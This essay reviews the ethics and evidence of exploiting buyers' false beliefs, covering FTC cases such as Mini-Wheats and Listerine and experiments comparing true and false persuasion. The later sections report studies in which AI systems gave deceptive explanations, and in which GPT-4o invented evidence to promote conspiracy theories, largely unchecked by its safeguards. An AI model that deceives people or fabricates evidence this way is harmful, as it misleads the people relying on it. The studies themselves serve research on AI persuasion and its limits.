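The law has traditionally been lenient towards people who profit from mistakes they did not cause. Francis Wharton says in his nineteenth-century treatise *A Commentary On The Law Of Contracts* that neither party to a bargain has to correct the other's unexpressed misconceptions. He cites Smith v. Hughes, in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. The English court held that the seller's silence alone did not entitle the trainer to back out.

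This leniency is reasonable because sellers can't know what every buyer believes, buyers can ask questions, and people would have less reason to find things out if they had to give the information away. But none of this excuses the chicken producer who relies on shoppers' mistake about hormones, because the facts are public and a line of print would correct the mistake.

*Information Disclosure in Sales* (Holley 1998) argues that salespeople have a general obligation to give buyers the information they need to judge reasonably whether to buy. Breakey treats the salesperson's role as a reason for buyers to expect a one-sided pitch. Both views can be right up to a point. A shopper should not expect a chicken producer to volunteer that his rival is cheaper, but she can fairly expect that a feature he advertises distinguishes his chicken from his rival's.

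Causing a mistake is worse than exploiting one in at least one respect, because it adds a false belief that may outlast the sale and spread to other people. But the buyer can lose the same amount of money either way, and how the seller uses the mistake probably matters more than where it came from. A shopkeeper who says nothing while a confused customer picks up a chicken has failed to help her. But a producer who chose his slogan because she was confused planned to use her mistake, and he seems nearly as much to blame as if he had caused it.

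Being consistent about this is harder when the mistaken belief is useful. Suppose a survey found that smokers greatly overestimate their risk of lung cancer. Few people would expect a health department to pay for advertisements reassuring them. That reaction is easy to explain by concern about harm, but not by respect for smokers. If the department designed its next campaign around the exaggerated fear, it would be treating smokers much as the producer treats his customers.

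### Does targeting make it worse?

Sebastian Holmen (2023), in *Is it getting too personal?*, argues that personalised advertising threatens people's autonomy no more than generic advertising does. He imagines two retailers selling a bread maker, both of which always show customers a more expensive deluxe model first to influence how they see the price. One emails random addresses, and the other emails only people whose data suggest they are likely to buy. Holmen says that if one retailer undermines autonomy, so does the other, because both exploit the same bias.

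He rejects several supposed differences. Some critics object that companies predict what people want without their consent, but so does a shop assistant who remembers that a customer always buys lace-up shoes and offers him laces. Others say that personalised advertisements narrow people's choices, but an advertisement for one shampoo doesn't stop anyone from buying another. Personalisation also doesn't have to be more secretive. A retailer could announce either method, and an inscrutable algorithm could also rewrite advertisements for a random list of people.

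Holmen takes one difference more seriously, which is that an advertiser who knew each person's weaknesses, and when she was most tired, might exploit more people than one using generic advertisements. He grants that more violations of autonomy would make personalised advertising worse, but says nobody yet knows whether companies can target people this way effectively. He also cites evidence that advertisements work less well when people notice that a company has used their personal information in a way that seems inappropriate.

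The best reply starts from this concession and questions Holmen's assumption that both kinds of advertising are equally likely to be deceptive. That may be true of their wording but not of their effect on the people who see them. Suppose that 200 in every 1,000 smokers wrongly believe that additives are what make cigarettes deadly. An "additive-free" advertisement shown to 1,000 smokers at random reaches about 200 of these people. If a delivery system finds an audience in which 600 in 1,000 hold the belief, the same advertisement reaches three times as many. As in the chicken example, the system may need only sales records to find that audience, not a profile of anyone's weaknesses.

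Holmen could answer that the company would reach just as many mistaken smokers by showing the advertisement to 3,000 people at random. He would be right that being selected by software doesn't make any of these smokers more deceived. But the random campaign would also reach 2,400 people who know better, so it would cost more and be more likely to draw complaints. Holmen also sets aside whether personalised advertising is wrongfully exploitative, which is the natural accusation against a company that knowingly pays to reach people because they are mistaken.

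None of this is an objection to personalisation itself. A health department could use the same data to find the 600 mistaken smokers and tell them that smoke from additive-free tobacco also causes cancer.

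## False health claims in shops and what happened to sales when they stopped

It is hard to measure how much a product's sales depend on a false belief, because companies rarely give up a profitable claim voluntarily. American regulators have sometimes forced them to. Rao and Wang (2015), in *Demand for "Healthy" Products*, studied what happened to sales in four such cases.

The researchers started with 135 FTC cases about health claims and excluded online scams, products outside their data and products with too few purchases. That left Kellogg's Frosted Mini-Wheats cereal, Dannon's Activia yogurt and DanActive yogurt drink, and a supplement called Airborne. Each company settled with the FTC and agreed to drop the disputed claims, but kept selling the products.

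Some of the claims exaggerated real findings. From January 2008, Kellogg advertised Mini-Wheats as "clinically shown to improve kids' attentiveness by nearly 20%". The FTC said that only about half the children in the study Kellogg cited improved at all, and about one in nine improved by 20% or more. Children who ate the cereal were on average just under 11% more attentive than children who ate no breakfast, but that comparison gave parents no reason to choose this cereal over another. Dannon could still say that Activia helped digestion if it had good evidence, or if it made clear that the benefit required three servings a day.

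### How far sales fell

Rao and Wang used records from Nielsen, a market research company, of what 40,000 to 60,000 American households bought between 2004 and 2012. They compared each brand's market share before and after the FTC's order, and did the same for Quaker Oats, Swiss Miss puddings and Bausch & Lomb eye vitamins, which shoppers were unlikely to buy as substitutes. The four brands lost market share after the orders, while the comparison products had no significant loss. The brands' losses remained when Rao and Wang allowed for prices, advertising and competing brands. As a check, they also looked at earlier dates when sales had dipped, and the losses after those dates were smaller.

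| Product | Disputed claim | Order | Fall in monthly revenue after four months | Fall as a share of an average month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted Mini-Wheats | Makes children nearly 20 percent more attentive | April 2009 | $3.51 million | 28 percent |
| Activia | Relieves irregularity | December 2010 | $3.82 million | 12 percent |
| DanActive | Helps people avoid colds and flu | December 2010 | $0.40 million | 16 percent |
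| Airborne | Fights colds | August 2008 | $3.63 million | 67 percent |

The 67 percent figure probably overstates how much Airborne depended on its claim. People buy Airborne mostly during flu season, so the table compares a loss in a busy month with the revenue of an average month.

The result for Activia is the least convincing because Yoplait, a rival that was not part of the case, lost more market share than Activia did over the same four months. Rao and Wang suggest that the bad news about Activia may have also hurt Yoplait because the two brands appeal to similar people. But a third brand, Chobani, was growing quickly and could have taken customers from both.

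The evidence on Mini-Wheats is stronger because the cereal's market share rose after the claim appeared and fell back after the order. If the claim caused the whole rise, it brought Kellogg about $105 million in extra revenue by September 2010. Kellogg later agreed to a $4 million fund to settle a class action. A 4% profit margin on that revenue would have covered the settlement.

### Which buyers left

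After the order, households that had never bought Mini-Wheats before the claim appeared cut back more than established customers did. The other three brands had made their claims since launch, so Rao and Wang had no earlier customers to compare. Instead, they counted each brand's new customers every year. Around the time of the order, that number began to fall for all three brands. The brands also lost some loyal customers, but that decline was less steep.

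One explanation is that new customers rely on what the packet says, while regular customers already know whether they like the product. New customers of any product are also more likely to stop buying it, though for Mini-Wheats the drop was sharpest at the time of the order. But regular customers may have been just as mistaken about the claim. A mother who has served Mini-Wheats for a year and seen her son's school reports improve has what looks like her own evidence for the claim, and she may keep buying the cereal because she still believes it.

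### What a fall in sales can show

Suppose 100 people a day buy a cereal with a false claim on the front, and 70 a day buy it after the company removes the claim. Some of the 30 lost buyers may have believed the claim. Others may have noticed the box only because of the large lettering, and would have bought it with any bold slogan. Others may have read that the company had misled people and switched to a brand they trusted more. Some of the remaining 70 may still believe the claim because they never heard that it was false. The drop of 30 could therefore be larger or smaller than the number of people who were buying the cereal because they believed the claim.

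Rao and Wang acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of removing the claims from the effect of the news coverage. The coverage may have mattered a great deal, because Kellogg had stopped showing the two disputed television advertisements before its order, and DanActive's national television advertising had ended almost two years before its order. For Mini-Wheats, the main changes in April 2009 were to the boxes and the news coverage of the settlement by the Associated Press, Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal*.

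Bad publicity can lose a company more sales than it gained from the false belief. In Brugman's *Debunking the corporate paint shop*, 657 British participants saw an Instagram advertisement in which a fictional clothing company boasted about its record on the environment, gender equality or child labour. Half then read a message debunking the boast. The message more than cancelled the advertisement's effect, leaving people with a negative view of the brand and little interest in buying from it.

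Removing a whole advertisement makes the result even harder to interpret. *Deceptive Claims using Fake News Advertising* (Rao, 2018) studied advertisements that imitated news stories to sell products such as acai cleanses and teeth whiteners. The FTC shut down the advertisements but left the sellers' websites open. Interest in the products fell, although some consumers turned to ordinary advertisements instead. Chicago Booth Review's *When Marketers Fudge Facts, Consumers Are Taken In* adds that purchases on regular sites such as Amazon rose. The fall in interest shows that the fake news advertisements had been attracting customers, but honest advertisements in the same place might have attracted some of them too.

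### Correcting the belief and leaving the advertisement alone

A more direct approach is to show people the same advertisement and correct the false belief for only some of them. Fong, Guo and Rao (2022), in *Debunking Misinformation about Consumer Products*, did this for three ingredients that some brands call harmful without good evidence: aluminium in deodorant, fluoride in toothpaste and genetically modified ingredients in nutrition shakes.

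*How Debunking Consumers' Misbeliefs Shapes Their Spending* (Mohammed and Vazrapu, 2024) describes two experiments, the first with about 7,000 participants and the second with about 14,000. Some participants saw an advertisement containing misinformation, while others saw an ordinary one. Some also saw a correction from a regulator, the news media or a competing company. Participants then chose between products that differed in their ingredients and other features, under rules that gave them a reason to choose as they would in a shop. The researchers used these choices to work out how much people would pay for a product with or without a particular ingredient, and asked what they believed about that ingredient before and after.

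The misleading advertisements reduced what people would pay for a product containing the ingredient, but only among those who had started with correct beliefs. They did this by convincing these people that the ingredient was harmful. People who already held that false belief did not significantly change what they would pay.

The corrections also worked on false beliefs that people had held before the experiment. Those who had thought an ingredient was harmful changed their beliefs the most. For aluminium and genetically modified ingredients, which most participants had been wrong about, the amount this group would pay also rose the most. The researchers found no sign that corrections made people cling to their mistakes.

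A correction from a regulator raised what people would pay in all three categories. One from the media did so for deodorant and toothpaste, and one from a competitor did so for toothpaste and nutrition shakes. Regulators may have done best because people trust them more. But *Correcting Corrective Advertising* (Gupta, 2023) describes a 1972 experiment in which the source of the correction made no difference, whether it was a government agency, a consumer organisation, a competitor or the brand itself. That experiment measured attitudes towards the brand, not what people would pay.

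Fong and colleagues had a comparison group that saw no correction, which Wilson and Lusk's chicken study lacked. Their experiment therefore gives better evidence than the FTC cases about how much people will pay because of a false belief. It gives weaker evidence about what happens in shops, because participants chose soon after reading the correction, and a shopper might have forgotten it by the time she next bought deodorant. An advertising platform could avoid this problem by correcting the belief for a random group of users and recording what they later bought.

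### Companies that did not start the mistake

Fong and colleagues also simulated how established companies would respond to a new competitor that advertises its deodorant as free of aluminium. Each company could do nothing, pay for a campaign to correct the mistaken belief, or launch its own aluminium-free deodorant.

Correcting the mistake was more profitable than doing nothing, but the established companies did best when they all launched ingredient-free products. Mohammed and Vazrapu say this would earn them about $1.42 per consumer in deodorant, $1.28 in toothpaste and $0.25 in nutrition shakes. A company that pays for a correction also helps every competitor whose products contain aluminium, and gives up the chance to sell to people who will pay extra to avoid the ingredient. The researchers did not know the companies' actual costs, so the best choice for a particular company could be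 different.

This supports the earlier suggestion that a chicken producer has little reason to tell shoppers that no brand uses hormones. Competition does not correct the mistake here because each company can make money from it, even if none started it and every "aluminium-free" label is true.

In an interview for *Office Hours*, from Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, Anita Rao said that companies can defend these products by saying "we're just responding to consumers". That defence is reasonable if the company sells only to people who have already made up their minds. But a shopper who had never worried about aluminium may start to when she sees that a brand she trusts now sells a version without it. A company that set out to exploit the false belief would then be spreading it. Rao thinks the only solution is a credible correction from a regulator or another third party.

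### Listerine and beliefs that outlast the claim

Regulators can also make a company correct its own false claims. The leading American case is the D.C. Circuit's *Warner-Lambert Company, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (1977), a federal appeals court ruling about Listerine mouthwash. Warner-Lambert had advertised Listerine directly to consumers as a remedy for colds and sore throats since 1921. The FTC found that it was not a remedy for either. Listerine kills bacteria in the mouth, but viruses cause colds, and gargling does not get the active ingredients to where those viruses enter the body.

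In 1975 the FTC ordered the company to stop making the claim and to include a correction in its next $10 million of Listerine advertising, about a year's worth. The company had to state that, "Contrary to prior advertising," Listerine neither prevents colds and sore throats nor makes them milder. The FTC's test for requiring a correction was whether the advertising had played a substantial role in creating or reinforcing a false belief that matters to buyers, and whether that belief was likely to last after the advertising stopped.

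The court accepted this test and found that Listerine met it, partly because of the company's own market research. About 70 percent of consumers remembered colds and sore throats as a main theme of Listerine's advertising. In summer, about six months after the company last broadcast the claim, the figure was still 64 percent. About 60 percent rated Listerine one of the best mouthwashes for colds and sore throats, though some of them may have thought no mouthwash did much good. One expert expected the belief to decline by no more than 5 percent a year. If 60 percent of people hold a belief and one in twenty of them gives it up each year, 46 percent still hold it after five years.

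Warner-Lambert argued that the FTC could only forbid future deception. The court replied that without a correction, even accurate advertisements would continue the old deception, because people would go on buying Listerine for their colds. It noted that the company was now advertising, probably truthfully, that Listerine killed the germs that cause bad breath, and that this emphasis on germs fitted closely with the old health claim. A true advertisement could therefore sell more Listerine because of a false belief the company had spent decades creating.

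The court removed the words "Contrary to prior advertising". It thought the rest of the order would attract enough attention, and that humiliating the company was not justified when it might have acted in good faith. Judge Robb dissented from the requirement to run corrections. He objected that even a true advertisement for Listerine as a breath freshener would have to include a statement about colds. He also thought the test would cover almost any advertisement that the FTC ordered a company to stop running.

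Time's *Corrective ads for Listerine* reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The corrections ran for 16 months and were only partly successful. Afterwards, more than half of buyers still said Listerine's supposed medicinal effects were a key reason for choosing it. *The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company Image* (Armstrong, Franke and Russ, 1982) used four rounds of national telephone surveys and found a small but statistically significant fall in the company's image over the campaign.

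An experiment in 1976 had already suggested that the correction weakened people's true belief that Listerine killed germs as well as their false belief that it helped with colds. A fall in sales after a correction may therefore be partly due to customers who have stopped believing something true. If old beliefs can survive a $10 million campaign, many of the people who kept buying Mini-Wheats or Airborne after the FTC's orders may also have been acting on the old claims.

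The FTC won the Listerine case but has rarely ordered corrective advertising since. Gupta counts only two settlements that required it in the following twenty years. The next court case concerned Doan's, a painkiller that Novartis had advertised as better than its rivals for back pain. The FTC required Doan's advertising and packaging to state that there was no evidence for this claim. The requirement applied for at least a year and until Novartis had spent $8 million on advertising.

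Gupta thinks the main obstacle is that the FTC has to design a separate campaign for each case and then check that the company carries it out. Delay also makes corrections less effective. In the US government's case against Philip Morris and other tobacco companies, more than fifteen years of appeals weakened the required statements, and some were not due to appear until July 2023.

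## Experiments that set true messages against false ones

Sales records can suggest how much a false claim about children's attentiveness was worth to Kellogg, but not whether an accurate claim in the same place on the box would have sold as much cereal. To find that out, researchers have to show people true and false messages that are otherwise alike. Several teams have run experiments of this kind, mostly to test for a truth advantage, the hypothesis that true messages persuade better than false ones when other things are equal. Their results conflict, partly because each team held different factors constant.

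### Writers who had to use true or false material

The best evidence for a truth advantage is *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), which reports four experiments with 4,607 participants in total. In two of them, writers tried to convince people of a claim in a short message. In the other two, they tried to attract as much attention as possible. People wrote the messages in one experiment of each pair, and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, wrote them in the other. The researchers told some writers to use information they believed to be true, told others to use information they believed to be false, and let the rest choose. A separate group of people then rated the messages.

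As Setionago (2026) reports in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*, readers found the messages meant to be true more persuasive and more interesting, and were more willing to share them. The false messages often made readers believe the claim less than before. If someone argues that cycling is healthy by saying that cyclists live to 150, you may wonder why they had no better argument and start to doubt the claim.

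How persuasive readers found a message depended mainly on how true it seemed. Sharing depended mostly on whether the message evoked positive emotions and gave people something to talk about. GPT-3.5 wrote more persuasive messages than people did, especially when told to be truthful.

These results show that lies persuade poorly when readers find them implausible, but not that a lie nobody notices would persuade less than the truth. The writers in the false group also had to use false information even when a good true argument was available, whereas real liars can save their lies for points where the facts don't support their case.

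An earlier version of the paper had the bolder title *Truth Wins*. The experiments used mostly Western, educated participants and did not examine repetition or source credibility, both of which advertisers rely on heavily.

### Speakers whose audience could not check

Readers can reject a claim about cycling because they already know something about the subject. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) made such knowledge much less useful. They asked 100 students at the University of California, San Diego, to record two 30-second videos each. For one video, the student saw a headline and picture from the front page of the *New York Times* and described the event. For the other, the student saw a blank screen and could either make up an event or admit that the screen was blank. The great majority made one up. Students earned $10 for each video that a viewer believed.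 The researchers then showed 193 people online 20 videos each and paid them for correctly guessing which were true.

The students expected viewers to believe 67 percent of the true videos and 51 percent of the false ones. Viewers believed 56 percent of the true videos and 52 percent of the false ones. True videos therefore had an advantage of four percentage points, a quarter of the 16 points the students expected.

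Viewers knew that half the videos were false, so they were probably more suspicious than people usually are when someone tells them the news. They also had little to judge by except the speaker's face and manner. An invented plane crash doesn't contradict anything a viewer knows, and viewers moved on too quickly to have looked up many of the stories.

Overconfidence in the truth also appeared outside the student experiments, in a survey of 1,011 Americans. Respondents considered a man selling his car. A buyer asks whether his dog ever travelled in it, and he says no. Forty-six percent thought the buyer would believe him if this was true, and 27 percent thought so if it was a lie, although his answer was the same.

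Gneezy and Serra-Garcia then tested whether this overconfidence keeps people honest. Another 276 students chose whether to record a true video or a false one. Some were offered $10 for either kind, while others were offered $10 for a true video and $20 for a false one. Some would be paid only if a viewer believed them, and others regardless of what the viewer thought. The table shows how many chose to record a true video.

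| | Same pay for truth and lies | Double pay for lies |
|---|---|---|
| Paid only if a viewer believes the video | 94 percent | 67 percent |
| Paid regardless | 90 percent | 18 percent |

When lying paid double, two-thirds of the students still told the truth when they needed someone to believe them, but fewer than one in five did when they didn't need to be believed. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia conclude that people tell the truth partly because they think it is more persuasive.

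Overconfidence seems to explain less than it first appears to. A student with the average expectations from the earlier experiment would expect a lie to earn 51 percent of $20, or $10.20, and the truth to earn 67 percent of $10, or $6.70. She would therefore expect to gain $3.50 by lying, even though she overrated how persuasive the truth was. If she had known the real rates, the gain would have been $4.80, and if she hadn't needed to persuade anyone, it would have been $10. A student who would give up $5 to avoid lying would therefore tell the truth when she had to persuade someone, whether or not she overrated the truth, and lie when she didn't.

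Sixty-two percent of the speakers in the earlier experiment expected their true video to do better, by 34 points on average, so overconfidence may have led some of them to choose it. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia find that the choices fit a mixture of overconfidence, caution about risk and a moderate dislike of lying. But an advertiser who measures which messages work would soon lose that overconfidence and so have one less reason to be honest.

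True claims also persuade poorly when nobody argues for them. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), some participants answered reasoning questions and then saw a single line from an AI assistant naming an answer. Among those who had chosen a different answer and never learned which was right, 25 percent switched when the assistant's answer was true and 32 percent when it was false. True answers did better in conversations, mainly when the other person was already confident.

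### Selected facts and wrong verdicts

In the experiments with written messages and videos, "false" described the information in the message. But a message can be accurate in every sentence and still be one-sided. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues varied slant and accuracy separately in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (2025). They used language models to write articles that were either positive or negative about their subject. Some articles used only selected facts from mainstream news reports, some exaggerated, and some contained fabrications.

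The false articles strongly affected readers' feelings and opinions, but no more than the selected facts did. Suppose three of a chain's 500 restaurants gave customers food poisoning last year. An article that describes all three cases at length and never mentions the other 497 restaurants is accurate, but it may put readers off the chain as much as an article that invents ten more cases.

This tie counts against the idea that either truth or lies have a special power to persuade. It also shows that the accuracy of an article's sentences is a poor guide to the opinion a reader takes away.

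Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, found that deceptive explanations from an AI persuaded people more than honest ones. They asked 1,192 Americans to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could change their rating. Some saw only a verdict, "This is true" or "This is false". Others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Half of the feedback was deceptive, calling true statements false and false statements true.

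Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings of true headlines by 0.40 points more than honest explanations did, and their ratings of false headlines by 0.29 points more. Adding a reason to a wrong verdict lowered belief in true headlines by a further 0.72 points and raised belief in false ones by a further 0.32.

The comparison between honest and deceptive explanations is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured how far a rating moved in either direction. Suppose someone gives a true headline a 4. An honest explanation can move her up by one point at most, while a deceptive one can move her down by three. If people start out roughly right, lies will seem more persuasive by this measure even if people trust every verdict equally. The researchers also had not planned this comparison. They selected the explanations for quality, so the results don't show how persuasive an ordinary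 lie would be.

One of the paper's trivia examples is also mislabeled. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, when flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines don't depend on this item, but the error shows that someone has to decide what counts as false.

The researchers also checked whether each explanation, if true, would support its verdict. Deceptive explanations that failed this check raised belief in false headlines by about a third of a point less than those that passed, though there was no clear difference for true headlines. Readers did, then, sometimes notice bad logic. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected from the deceptive explanations.

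Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) found a much larger gap in favour of truth in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*. They showed eight short statements about climate change, four true and four false, to 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland. On a scale from 1 to 6, average agreement was 4.5 with the true statements and 3.31 with the false ones.

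But agreeing with a statement doesn't show that someone was persuaded by it. Most participants already believed in climate change, with an average score of 4.9 out of 6, and no group rated the claims without reading the statements first. Much of the gap may therefore reflect prior beliefs. The gap was also almost a full point smaller for each point lower a participant scored on belief in climate change. If that relationship is linear, someone near the middle of the scale would agree with the true and false claims about equally, and a firm sceptic would agree more with the false ones.

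The experiment gives better evidence about rhetoric, because the researchers randomly assigned whether a statement came with a persuasion technique. They tested seven techniques, including name-calling, loaded language and appeals to what most people think. On average, the techniques lowered agreement with true claims by 0.15 points and had no clear effect on agreement with false ones. Name-calling lowered agreement with both true and false claims.

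Two techniques raised agreement only with the false claims. Attributing a false claim to climate experts raised agreement by about 0.17 points, and presenting the issue as a choice between two extremes raised it by about 0.09. These effects are small compared with the 1.2-point gap between true and false claims. Still, they suggest that citing experts can make a false claim slightly more persuasive, while true claims may be best stated plainly.

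### Vaccine stories on Facebook

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which messages each participant saw. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, distinguishes whether truth has an advantage in a single exchange from whether it has one across a whole society. The second depends on how many people see each message as well as how persuasive it is.

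Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, put the two together for Covid-19 vaccines. They worked in three steps:

1. In survey experiments with 18,725 people, they measured how reading about vaccines changed people's intention to get vaccinated.
2. They used ratings from members of the public and machine learning to predict the effect of each of 13,206 vaccine-related links that people had shared on Facebook.
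3. They combined each link's predicted effect with the number of times that Facebook's roughly 233 million American users had seen it.

Some of these links led to stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. Seeing a flagged story reduced people's intention to get vaccinated more than seeing an unflagged one did, but flagged links received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3 percent, according to VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation*. In total, unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about the vaccine reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much as flagged stories did. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* puts the fall in vaccination intentions at about 2.3 percentage points.

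Suppose, for example, that a flagged post lowers each viewer's chance of getting vaccinated by two percentage points, and 100,000 people see it. An accurate story about a death lowers the chance by half a percentage point, but 20 million people see it. The post prevents 2,000 vaccinations, and the story prevents 100,000.

Stories about rare deaths after vaccination were among the most viewed on Facebook. As with the advertisements for additive-free cigarettes, a reader can learn something true from them, that a healthy person died after a vaccination, and wrongly conclude that the vaccine would probably be dangerous for her. The study measured the effect on vaccination intentions, so the 46-fold figure doesn't show how many readers made this mistake. But according to a release from MIT Sloan (2024), the only reliable predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that vaccines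 harm health. Such headlines lowered intentions whether or not they were accurate.

The estimate needs some caution. People scrolling through Facebook may pay less attention to a headline than survey participants do. Unflagged stories aren't necessarily accurate, since fact-checkers can't check everything. Facebook also showed posts to fewer people after fact-checkers flagged them, so fact-checking may partly explain the small audience for these false stories, which might otherwise have spread much further.

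### Why the results differ

The table compares the six main studies. The third column shows whether people could have judged the message from what they knew or by looking it up.

| Study | What the comparison kept the same | Could the audience check? | What was false | What persuaded better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay and colleagues | The writer's task | Often, from general knowledge | The supporting information | True messages |
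| Gneezy and Serra-Garcia | The speaker and the reward for being believed | Hardly at all | The whole story | True videos, slightly |
| Allen and colleagues, generated articles | The slant | Probably not the details | Some of the supporting information | Neither |
| Danry and colleagues | The headline and the AI system | Only from general knowledge | The verdict | Deceptive explanations, by a measure that may favour them |
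| Bruns and colleagues | The topics and the general style | Often, from what they already believed | The conclusion | True statements, but with no measure of earlier agreement |
| Allen and colleagues, Facebook | Very little | Yes, if they made the effort | Claims in the flagged stories | Flagged stories per view, unflagged stories in total |

True messages had the largest advantage over false ones when people already knew something about the subject. The advantage nearly disappeared for the invented news events, which people knew nothing about. This fits the theoretical models in which people reject stories that clash with what they already believe, whether or not those beliefs are right. The climate sceptics, for example, probably found the true statements less plausible than the false ones.

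The studies also test different things. Some keep the conclusion the same and change only the support for it, which tests whether lying helps a persuader with a fixed aim. Others change the conclusion too, which tests whether it is easier to persuade people of a true belief than a false one. Advertisers usually have the fixed aim of selling their product, so the experiments with written messages and generated articles are the most relevant to them. One of these found that true support works better, and the other found no difference.

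Those two experiments may disagree because their lies differed in quality. In the first, many readers could tell that something was wrong with the false messages. In the second, the fabrications appeared inside articles, among details that few readers could have questioned. A language model can easily produce falsehoods of the second kind, so an experiment in which people make up clumsy lies on demand may overstate the advantage of truth.

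The Facebook study found that false stories were more persuasive per view, which seems to contradict both, but it did not hold the strength of the claims constant. A false story can say that a vaccine is killing large numbers of people, while an accurate one can report only actual deaths. If stronger suggestions of harm put more people off vaccination, false stories have an advantage because their writers can exaggerate the harm as much as they like, not because readers prefer falsehoods.

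### What a persuader gains from being allowed to lie

According to the argument about the two vitamin companies, a persuader who is free to mislead should do at least as well as one limited to the truth, because it can use the truth whenever that works better. Experiments that compare true messages with false ones don't test this. Fay and colleagues told some writers to use false information and others to be truthful, so neither group could choose between the two, as the company that is free to mislead can.

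The writers who were free to choose how accurate to be are a better match. When asked to persuade, they mostly told the truth, and readers rated their messages nearly as truthful as those of writers who had to be accurate. When asked to attract attention, they were less truthful, but this did not make readers more interested or more willing to share. Similarly, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a chatbot told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than one given ordinary instructions to use information.

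So being allowed to lie gave people little advantage in these experiments. One reason may be that people don't know which lies will work. The students who made videos had some idea which of their true stories would convince viewers, but their predictions about their lies were no better than guesses.

A persuader who can test messages doesn't need to predict which will work best. Suppose a company's true advertisements bring in 4 to 6 sales per 1,000 viewers, with an average of 5, while its false ones bring in 0 to 9, with an average of 3. An experiment that compares averages will find a clear advantage for the true ones, but a company that tests all the advertisements and keeps the best will end up with a false one. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a related point about rumours. He argues that people prefer true information, other things being equal, but that falsehoods have the advantage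 of not being constrained by reality.

A persuader who isn't limited to only true or only false claims can also combine the two. *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* (2022) describes two survey experiments in which people were more likely to believe a false claim when a true one came before it, even if the two had no logical connection. Putting the false claim first made people less likely to believe the message as a whole. A company selling vitamins may therefore make a lie about them more believable by saying something accurate first.

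The argument about the vitamin companies therefore still holds after these experiments, but they suggest that the freedom to lie may help a persuader less than it seems, because selected facts can achieve so much. This requires useful facts, which are surprisingly easy to find. When millions of people get vaccinated, some will die soon afterwards for unrelated reasons. The seller of a vitamin pill that does nothing for colds can truthfully quote customers who took it all winter and never caught one. A rule that every sentence must be accurate would do very little to restrict this seller or protect buyers.

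## Chatbots told to argue for and against conspiracy theories

If selected facts can persuade nearly as well as lies, a persuader who has to be accurate should be only slightly less persuasive. Researchers can test this by requiring a language model to be accurate and measuring how much less persuasive it becomes. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran this test with conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Conspiracy theories make the test hard because a chatbot arguing for one usually has to argue against the facts.

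Across four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot told to argue for or against the theory. People typed four or five messages on average, over five to ten minutes, and then rated the theory again. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence for either side.

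One participant wondered whether the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated this 49. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, made up evidence to argue that it was true, and the rating rose to 99. In a second conversation, the same model rebutted the false claims, and the rating fell to 10.

Most people's beliefs changed much less. Standard GPT-4o raised belief in a theory by an average of 11.9 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.9 points when arguing against it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's safeguards did little to restrain the model, since it tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where it was told to. A version that researchers had altered to rarely refuse requests produced similar results.

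Although the averages don't show it, large changes in belief with the altered version were more common among people who heard the case against their theory: 16 percent of them moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory persuaded many people that there might be some truth in it, while arguments against led a smaller number to largely abandon it. Even so, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and said they had learned more from them.

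None of the experiments had a control group. Costello and colleagues relied on earlier work in which people who talked to a chatbot about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. That work includes a 2024 study in *Science*, also led by Costello, about which the journal has issued an expression of concern. Phelan wrote in a summary for the journal's publisher that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers say a reanalysis supports the original findings. A control group would have shown whether ratings drift when people just answer twice. If ratings drifted up by two points, the real effects of standard GPT-4o would be 9.9 points for the theories and 14.9 against.

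### What the chatbot lost when it had to be accurate

In a further experiment with 818 people, the researchers added a truth constraint. They no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An AI system with web access then rated the accuracy of the chatbot's factual claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted those below 40 as false.

| Chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
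|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered GPT-4o | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5 percent | 11.8 percent |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Standard GPT-4o with truth constraint | +4.55 | −10.98 | 5.9 percent | 4.0 percent |

The constraint removed 7.35 of the 11.9 points (about 62 percent) by which standard GPT-4o had raised belief. It made no clear difference to arguments against the theories, which were already mostly accurate.

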